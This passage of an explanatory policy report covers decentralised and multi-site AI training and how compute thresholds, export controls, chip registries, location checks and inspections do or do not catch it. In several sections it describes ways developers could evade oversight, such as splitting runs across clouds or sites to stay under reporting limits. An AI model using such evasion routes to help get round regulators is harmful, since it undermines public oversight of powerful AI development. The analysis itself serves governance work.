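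If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the computation needed by another 1.5, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a run on one site (10,000 is roughly 8 to the power 4.4, and 1.5 to the power 4.4 is about 6). Researchers have tested nothing close to 10,000 sites. Charles and colleagues went up to eight sites and models of about 10 billion parameters. Decoupled DiLoCo used sixteen learners for part of a run with a 2-billion-parameter model and found no clear loss. Covenant-72B, a much larger model, had 20 participants, but nobody has trained the same model on the same data in a single data centre for comparison.

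The penalty depends on the number of sites rather than the number of chips. It would therefore be much smaller for a few data centres with 100,000 chips each than for thousands of separate home computers.

### Whether decentralised runs can catch up

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that decentralised training at the scale of the leading models was probably technically feasible. INTELLECT-1 had used only two basic methods to save bandwidth. Adding 4-bit numbers and sparsification would in theory allow a model eight times as large, and sending data while computation continues would double that again. A model 16 times as large, with 16 times as much training text, would take 256 times the training compute. The estimate could be too optimistic because some of these methods are untested in combination or at scale, though Covenant-72B has since shown that several of them work together.

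Gathering enough chips is harder. The largest decentralised runs had about a thousandth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered one of the largest models of the time. But they had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while leading models had grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 every year. A thousandfold gap would then close in ln 1,000 / ln 4 = 5.0 years, at the end of 2030. (Epoch's own figure is five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000.)

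The time needed to catch up depends heavily on the growth rate. If decentralised runs grew tenfold a year instead of 20-fold, catching up would take ten years, and if they grew only fivefold, they would never catch up.

There are good reasons to expect slower growth. The first runs were tiny, so a project could grow enormously by attracting a few dozen well-equipped participants. Epoch AI looked at two older networks to see how large such projects could get. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training compute of GPT-4, but its machines couldn't have trained a model at that speed. The equipment that runs Bitcoin can't train AI models, but it is worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI site capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

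These comparisons suggest that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times as large as they were in 2025. Epoch AI thinks growth could therefore continue at the current rate for three to six years, but its numbers imply a shorter period. At 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8 years.

Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the leading developers' training compute meanwhile grew fivefold a year for five years, their largest runs would reach around 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 500 times what the Bitcoin-sized investment would allow with present chips. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, better chips would provide only about a sevenfold gain in that time.

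Idle chips could help in principle, since the largest data centre had less than 2% of the world's AI computing power when Epoch made its forecast. But five companies own most of that power, and they can use it more efficiently in their own data centres than by lending it to a slow network. A decentralised project has to pay owners more than they could earn by renting out their chips elsewhere, or find people who will contribute for other reasons.

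Decentralised training runs seem to have grown more slowly in 2026 than the trend of 20-fold a year. At that rate, a run almost six times as large as Covenant-72B would have been due by October, seven months after its publication, but nobody appears to have announced one. Large decentralised runs are rare and take months, so one late run wouldn't prove much. Still, the evidence supports Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading developers this decade. They may well produce useful models that are some years behind.

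### Linking one company's own sites

A large company can train across several sites much more easily, because it can lay its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes an example using 10 gigawatts of power, more than the largest US power station can supply. The data centres sit beside 23 gas-fired power stations in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and are connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Together they hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. In about 100 days at 30% of their peak speed, these chips could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4.

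The example uses ordinary data parallelism, with an exchange after every step. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes about 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. To keep the delay below 5%, each exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second.

Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre, so latency uses only a tenth of the available time. Moving the gradients in time requires a bandwidth of 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and 60 million times that of a 100-megabit home connection.

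| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Laying the fibre, including materials | $290 million |
| Network switches at the 23 sites | $120 million |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| AI servers | $150 billion |

The network between sites therefore adds less than 1% to construction costs, and at worst about five days to a 100-day run. By comparison, the Space Simulator's owners spent 44% of their budget on network cards and switches. Epoch AI's figure is much lower partly because it leaves out the networks inside each site, which are already included in the price of the servers and buildings.

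Nobody has built anything like this yet, but smaller tests have gone well. Nvidia says it trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The two sites, with some 3,000 chips in total, reached over 96% of the speed of training at a single site. Nvidia sells the equipment and software for such runs, so it has an interest in a good result. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between several data-centre buildings, though these were close together.

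The main reason to use several sites is electricity. Few places in the United States can supply several gigawatts to one customer, and requests for more than 200 megawatts can take over four and a half years to process. Power companies also worry that an AI developer might go bankrupt after they have built new lines for it. If that happened, they could more easily find other customers for several smaller supplies than for one large one.

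Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get the power. Long cables add points of failure and require permits in every state they cross. A new training method might also need more communication than the cables can carry, which would be less of a problem on a single site. Epoch thinks companies will link sites mainly when they want more than 10 gigawatts, and that each site will use between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. Even the smallest site in its example would draw as much power as all of Colossus did in March 2025.

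## Legal limits based on computing power

Some rules are based on the number of operations used to train a model, and others on the speed of a cluster or the performance of a single chip. Some laws would therefore treat a training run split between several data centres differently from the same run in one building, even though both can use the same number of operations.

| What the rule measures | Main examples | Who has to act | What officials can observe for themselves |
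|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act, California's SB 53 | The model's developer | Almost nothing, unless the developer or a cloud company discloses it |
| Cluster size | Executive Order 14110, a proposed treaty | The cluster's owner | Large buildings and their power supply, but not small clusters |
| Chip performance | US export rules | The seller and, since November 2026, some data centres | The chip's design and its declared shipments |

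### Training compute in the EU and three American states

The European Union's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, which GPT-4 was the first model to pass. A general-purpose model above the threshold counts as a "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold.

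The EU has no revenue test, so a small company has the same duties as Google once its model is large enough. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting H100s for that much computation would cost around $180 million at nanochat's cost per operation. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes computation for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning or other major changes the developer makes.

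All developers above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a short report with each new model, listing details such as the model's languages and intended uses. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

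The more demanding duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Their reports on new models must summarise their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the EU's disclosures go to regulators, while California's reports on new models go on the developer's website.

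New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same figures of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 also combines training compute with a revenue test.

### Who falls outside a rule that combines compute with revenue

A startup can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything, so it could spend $180 million on a training run and still have only California's lighter duties. SB 53 partly deals with this by also counting the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or have the same owner. A laboratory owned by a large company therefore counts as large. A minority investor without control would not change the startup's position.

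A rich company can also fall outside the rule if its model is small. Training AlphaFold took about a millionth of the computing power in the threshold set by California's SB 53, and the law covers only general models trained on broad data. An expert, rich or not, could train a specialised model that is dangerous in biology with much less computing power than the threshold.

People who modify a downloaded model are mostly exempt as well. SB 53 applies only to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold themselves, so the original developer's training run does not count against someone else who fine-tunes the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. The short fine-tuning run that produced s1-32B used far less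 than that.

Decentralised projects are still too small for any of these laws to apply. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU threshold and less than a two-hundredth of California's. If a project grew large enough, officials would have to decide who its developer was. Covenant-72B had organisers they could hold responsible. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes a possible future system in which the machines coordinate directly and nobody has to approve new members. No project had fully achieved this when the paper was written.

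California's legislators knew SB 53 left gaps. The law includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

### What officials can know about a training run

Officials can't see a training run's FLOP count from outside. They can estimate it from the number of chips and the running time, or from the number of parameters and tokens, but somebody has to give them those figures. Before a run begins, they can base an estimate only on the developer's plans.

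Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run between several cloud companies so that none of them sees how large it is. Low-communication training makes this easier because the parts rarely exchange data. Dividing the run would make a breach harder to notice, but it would not change the developer's legal duties under SB 53 or the AI Act, since both count the total computation wherever it takes place.

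Splitting up the computing is more effective against rules for individual data centres. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, discusses SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have required data centres to check the identity of a customer who rented enough computing to train a regulated model. A customer could have avoided the check by renting a third or a quarter of that amount from each of several companies.

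The essay's main objection is that any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies can afford to exceed it. If legislators raise the threshold to exempt those companies, better algorithms allow increasingly capable models to stay below it. The essay suggests that OpenAI's first reasoning models, which improve their answers by working on them for longer, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, even though the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of leading models.

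Trends in cost are consistent with both parts of this objection. If computing per dollar improves by 49% a year, the price of 10²⁶ FLOP will fall from $180 million to $18 million in just under six years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP models a year from now with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold. In just over two years, the computing needed to train an equally good model would also fall below the EU's threshold.

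A revenue test keeps small companies' duties lighter however cheap computing becomes, but it does not address capable models below the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. Either approach could keep the rules focused on the leading developers, but would not restore supervision of a capability that has become cheap to develop.

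### Executive Order 14110 and the single data centre

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, covered clusters as well as models. It required companies to report to the government their plans for training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, their security measures and their test results (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, which was still a thousand times what AlphaFold had used.

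Anyone who acquired, built or owned a large enough cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The cluster threshold applied to machines that met three conditions:

- They were together in a single data centre.
- A network of more than 100 gigabits a second connected them.
- Their combined peak speed for AI training was 10²⁰ operations a second.

At 40% of its peak speed, such a cluster would do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would therefore reach the compute threshold for models in about 29 days:

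10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds

At 16-bit precision, about 101,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. But the order did not specify the precision, and H100s are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so on a strict reading about 51,000 would have been enough.

The two thresholds were meant to catch the same projects, one through reports from developers and the other through reports from the owners of the machines. But the cluster threshold depended on the assumption that a large training run would take place at one site. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres, using 16-bit numbers, wouldn't have had to report either site, because neither would have reached 10²⁰ operations a second. Together the two sites could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in about 25 days, even if the distance between them slowed them by 4%, as Nvidia reported for its own two-site run.

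The company would still have had to report the model, but the government would have relied entirely on the company's honesty. The gap was wider for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who trained powerful models. Until the department set its own criteria, a model counted only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the single-site definition. A model that a foreign customer trained across two smaller sites would not have counted.

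This gap mattered most for training runs only slightly above the threshold. In Epoch AI's example of 23 linked sites, the sites average about 160,000 chips each, so the owner would have had to report each site separately.

### A treaty that would register small clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction, and its researchers have proposed far stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. No government has adopted the treaty, and the researchers describe its numbers as their best guesses.

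| What the treaty would limit | Amount | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, and monitoring in a declared facility |
| Training compute | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions such as medical AI |

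Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters and move them into declared facilities. For training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site. The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would cover models well behind the leaders, since 50 to 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025.

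The limit on cluster size is there to make the ban on large training runs enforceable. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, they would need about five years to reach the ban:

10²⁴ / (0.4 × 1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 158 million seconds

Someone with an unregistered cluster could start a forbidden run, but the model would be years out of date by the time it was finished. Scher and colleagues estimate that the run would take two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed. Their estimate is the better guide to what a skilled cheat could do, since some developers already train with 8-bit numbers. On the same assumptions, sixteen H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the treaty could not reliably stop secret medium-sized runs.

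A cheat could go faster by combining several small clusters. Twenty clusters of sixteen H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months at the slower rate, or about five weeks at the faster one, if they lost no time communicating. The treaty's definition of a cluster covers this case. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 gigabits a second connect them, or if they work together on a job over any network. Up to 14 servers trained INTELLECT-1. Each had eight H100s, half the permitted size, but together they would have counted as a cluster of up to 112.

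The definition therefore avoids the executive order's weakness in principle. Inspectors would still have to discover that the machines were cooperating, which is much harder than finding a large data centre. All three main decentralised runs used more than 10²² FLOP and would have needed approval. None reached the threshold for a ban, though Covenant-72B used nearly half that amount.

The treaty also limits a cluster's memory to that of sixteen H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Clusters of ordinary hardware would reach this limit before they reached the speed limit. It takes about 75 RTX 5090s to match the speed of sixteen H100s, but only 40 to match their memory. Eleven DGX Spark desktop computers would exceed the memory limit if inspectors counted all their memory, and at the launch price they would cost $44,000, not much more than the first Beowulf. Scher and colleagues chose their limit partly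 to leave hobbyists alone, and very few individuals own this much equipment, but university departments and small companies often do.

Better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. To control abilities equally well, the cluster limit would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and 0.2 (roughly one RTX 5090) after four. Nanochat's results for GPT-2 imply a slower rate of 1.7-fold a year, at which the limit would have to reach 0.2 after about eight years.

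Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty therefore also bans research that would make AI training more efficient. Without that ban, the computing limits would probably only delay dangerous models, though a delay of several years might still be worthwhile.

### American export rules for AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced computing chips to China since October 2022. The original rules also required a licence for many goods that an exporter knew would go into a Chinese supercomputer. They defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak speed of at least 100 petaFLOP/s at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Around 1,500 H100s together reach the 64-bit threshold. The volume limit distinguished one large machine from computers scattered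 around a city, but it also meant that whether a system counted as a supercomputer could depend on how far apart the owner put the racks.

The restrictions on single chips avoid this problem. They have used a measure called total processing performance (TPP) since the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export licences, revised them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 at 16-bit precision has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

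The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2025) explains that the controls cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. Without this second rule, a buyer could replace a few restricted chips with more small, efficient ones.

These limits apply to some products sold to gamers. A chip's score is based on the number format that gives the highest result, and by Nvidia's published speeds, an RTX 5090 scores about 6,700. In 2025 Nvidia released a slower version for China, the 5090 D, which scored about 4,750. Officials can check such figures from a chip's specifications or by testing a sample, and they have only a few manufacturers to watch, but they can't easily tell where a card goes after a shop sells it.

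The MTOPS rules rated complete computers, so buyers could avoid them by connecting uncontrolled PCs. The current rules cover a restricted chip even if the buyer orders only one. Officials still have to revise the limits as ordinary products get faster, and gaming cards now exceed the current limits much as desktop PCs exceeded the MTOPS limits twenty years ago.

The rules have changed repeatedly since 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some sales to China easier. Officials now judge each licence application for these chips on its merits,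 instead of presuming that they will refuse it.

By late 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a data centre in another country. The bureau had advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

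A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this. Its main condition, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), is that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for most sales to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where officials see a high risk of resale to China.

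The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s. This is much lower than the threshold in Executive Order 14110, about 101,000 H100s, but 47 times as high as the treaty's limit. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach California's.

Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't say, officials presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. A data centre that already has restricted chips also needs a licence before it starts providing this much computing to Chinese companies. Those that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to users.

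Splitting the chips between buildings does not avoid the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that officials count "linked data centers" together, meaning separate sites whose connections let them work as a single resource. The executive order's definition of a cluster did not cover training runs spread across sites in this way.

The definition is harder to apply when the sites have different owners. Suppose a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres and used low-communication training to combine them. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks, not counting losses from the slow connections. Officials might well treat the ten sites as linked, but each owner would see only its own rental, which would be below the limit.

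Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expect export controls to remain useful. Low-communication training lets people combine chips in different places, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips they need, so it does little to help a buyer who can't get enough of them.

The new rule may not survive in its present form. It is an interim rule, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. It has now issued the rule under its existing powers, so a company challenging the rule in court could make the obvious argument that those powers don't cover remote access.

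## Tracking dispersed hardware, and the dispute over controlling training

To apply a limit on computing power, officials first have to know that a training run is taking place. The largest runs are hard to miss because they need big buildings, as much electricity as a city and orders for tens of thousands of chips. Spreading the hardware out removes only some of these signs.

### What outsiders can see

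Power use is the clearest sign of a cluster. In March 2025 Colossus needed 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The new American rule on remote access applies at 758 H100s, which at that rate would draw about 1.1 megawatts, an ordinary amount for a data centre. The proposed treaty's limit of sixteen H100s would draw 24 kilowatts, slightly more than Avalon drew in 1998.

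Satellite images can show large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and Epoch AI uses them to help estimate the size of AI sites. The images are much less useful for small clusters in ordinary buildings.

Chip purchases are a more durable sign, since a developer needs at least as many chips when they are spread out. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* (2025) reports that only about a dozen companies own enough data centre computing power to train a leading model, even when several sites are combined. Governments could track those companies' purchases wherever the chips are installed. Companies that rent out computing power also record how much each customer uses.

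Training across several large sites can give observers another sign to track, because ordinary training methods need fast cables between the sites. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

| Sign | One large campus | One company's linked sites | Machines from many owners |
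|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Obvious | Obvious if each site is large | Hard to tell from ordinary use |
| Chip purchases | A few very large orders | The same orders, sent to more addresses | Many small purchases |
| Cables between sites | None | Large construction projects, unless the sites exchange little data | The ordinary internet |
| People who know | Staff, builders and suppliers | The same groups in more places | Organisers and participants |

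A project that pools home computers leaves few physical traces, but it usually has to advertise for participants. The organisers of Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B published detailed papers about their runs.

### Chip registries and customer records

A chip registry would list every advanced chip with its owner and location, and owners would report each sale or move. TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, so officials could check the list against a fairly complete count of production. Belfield's proposal for international AI institutions, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), includes an audited registry of this kind.

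No government appears to have a full registry yet. Malaysia is planning a similar but narrower scheme. Its trade minister announced in November 2026 that the government wanted to know who operates each data centre, where it is and how many AI chips it brings into the country, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The minister has acknowledged that some companies rented space in Malaysia, imported chips legally and then smuggled them abroad. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) adds that operators would declare only chips covered by American export controls, and that the government expects to present the bill to parliament in 2027.

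Malaysia also wants operators to disclose their electricity use, which could expose a data centre with far fewer chips than it imported. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that electricity use can't give an accurate count of chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, but neither always draws that much, and other equipment uses power too. A site drawing 10 megawatts would have about 14,000 H100s if nothing else used electricity, but only about 6,700 if the total came to 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

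The main drawback is the loss of confidentiality. Most Malaysian operators have promised not to reveal their customers' identities, and companies that rent out only the building may not know who is using the chips. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times wanted a secure reporting system before anything else.

The United States already collects some of this information through its remote-access rule. American companies can receive chips in Malaysia and the other four newly restricted countries without a licence, but they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers data centre customers that train models on behalf of a Chinese company. National Law Review notes that suppliers should keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers.

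### Checking where a chip is

The best-developed way to verify a chip's location uses the time a message takes to travel. Each modern AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key. A trusted server sends the chip a request that can be answered only with this key, then measures how long the reply takes. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because even light could not travel further and back in that time. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

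Signals travel through optical fibre at about two thirds of the speed of light, and cables rarely run straight. A chip's reply time therefore usually makes it seem further away than it is, so a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is distant. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several servers can narrow down the location. Chips near a sensitive border may need satellite checks. Owners would probably have to install antennas for these, and the scheme's operators would have to pay for satellite access.

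In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated this method as highly feasible within two to four years. It warned that the H100's protection against tampering was probably too weak, so secure checks might need new chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reported that a rudimentary version was working on H100s by September 2026, which suggests that manufacturers could add it to existing chips through an update. The method is probably good enough to catch careless smuggling, but a government would want stronger protection before relying on it to enforce a treaty.

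Nvidia already has a tracking product, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that sends Nvidia data about each chip's location, condition and use. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that the program can't switch a chip off and a smuggler could decline to install it as long as installation was voluntary.

That has begun to change. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to use Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the system covers more than 100,000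 chips so far. Even if each chip equalled three H100s, 100,000 of them would provide less than 2% of the computing power at the sites in Epoch AI's data.

Customers have to give their supplier a lot of information about their operations, which some foreign buyers will dislike. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the tracking bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement two and a half weeks later makes his account more believable.

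The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make exporters protect advanced AI chips against diversion. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* notes that manufacturers would also have to report credible signs of smuggling. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, though it had not at the time of that report. The defence bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, whose provisions on remote access could give the Commerce Department's new rule a firmer legal basis.

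Location checks would be much more effective against smuggling than against hidden training runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. A company can train a model on rented chips that never leave an approved building.

### Licences that expire

A time-limited licence would let a chip work only for a fixed period or number of operations. The chip would then need a new licence digitally signed by a regulator. In one version, offline licensing, the owner could load the new licence without connecting the chip to the internet. A smuggled chip would become useless when its licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. Governments could also pause large training runs by refusing to renew licences.

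This is the most intrusive of the proposals. An error or cyberattack could stop everyone's computers, including those of hospitals and banks, and a foreign buyer would have to trust the regulator not to cut it off in a political dispute. Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence without an off switch partly to avoid such suspicions.

No government requires such licences for AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals like these depend on technology that is not yet reliable enough for enforcement, including methods for securely counting a chip's operations and proving that a training run followed the rules. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and a check before each chip could connect.

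A milder idea is to limit how chips connect. Belfield suggests governments could allow wider exports of chips that can't easily join a large cluster. Low-communication training makes slow links between servers less of an obstacle, so Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls should focus more on the links inside each server and the speed of its memory.

### Inspections and whistleblowers

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one, but they need a registry of where each chip should be. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing, checking 60 at random will reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. Dispersal makes inspection more work. If the owner had spread the same chips evenly over 100 sites, inspectors would have to visit about 45 of them to check 60 random chips.

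American officials already inspect some foreign buyers, and Nvidia says it will make its own visits after delivery. A seller has a conflict of interest when it checks its customers. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had counted all its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities were investigating over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

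The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic on-site audits" as one of several ways to comply. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, objects that the text doesn't require random visits or short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare. Nuclear inspectors use surprise visits to prevent this. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce its requirements.

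Inspections intrude on customers' privacy, because inspectors enter rooms where several companies may keep confidential equipment. They also have a weakness that GAO found in the 1990s, when visits confirmed where a supercomputer was but not what it was doing.

A large secret training run would need engineers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which then needed House approval. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a whistleblower would receive 10% to 30% of any fine that resulted from original information. On a fine of $8.5 million, the amount an IBM subsidiary paid in 1998, the reward would be $850,000 to $2.55 million. The bill would also bar employers from punishing staff for lawful reports and give officials 60 days to open an investigation into a credible report.

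That bill covers illegal chip exports, not unsafe training. California's SB 53 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Whistleblowing doesn't require monitoring honest chip owners, although officials have to spend time on false or malicious reports. It works best against companies with many employees and would be much less useful against a small group working alone.

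### How the risks differ between distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues argue that policymakers often confuse distributed training, which one organisation coordinates, with decentralised training, which nobody controls centrally. The two use similar technology but create different problems.

Distributed training mainly helps companies that are already ahead. It lets them avoid local electricity shortages and keep growing, which could strengthen their lead. Smaller sites are harder to detect than one huge campus, but officials can still identify the company and order it to stop.

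Both forms make compute structuring easier. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies might detect it from the traffic between machines if the companies shared information with each other, but competitors have little reason to do so unless the law requires it. Kryś and colleagues also find that work on customer checks and monitoring is progressing too slowly.

Decentralised training could also spread advanced capabilities to more people. Kryś and colleagues expect this to be easiest in reinforcement learning, where a model may process text a thousand times for each update to its parameters. A Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory can run the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1, so it could generate training attempts but couldn't train the whole model.

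The other danger is that nobody could stop a decentralised model. Today's projects still have organisers, but if a project had none, a government would have no company it could order to shut the model down and no single site to disconnect.

Money may limit these projects for some time. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the main startups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. Renting H100s for a single training run at California's threshold would cost around $180 million. One startup hoped to train a model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but Covenant-72B, published in 2026, was still far below that level.

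Kryś and colleagues don't oppose decentralisation as such. It might let hospitals or car makers, for example, train a shared model without handing over private data. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the leading models and society has time to prepare defences.

### Whether computing power is still a workable point of control

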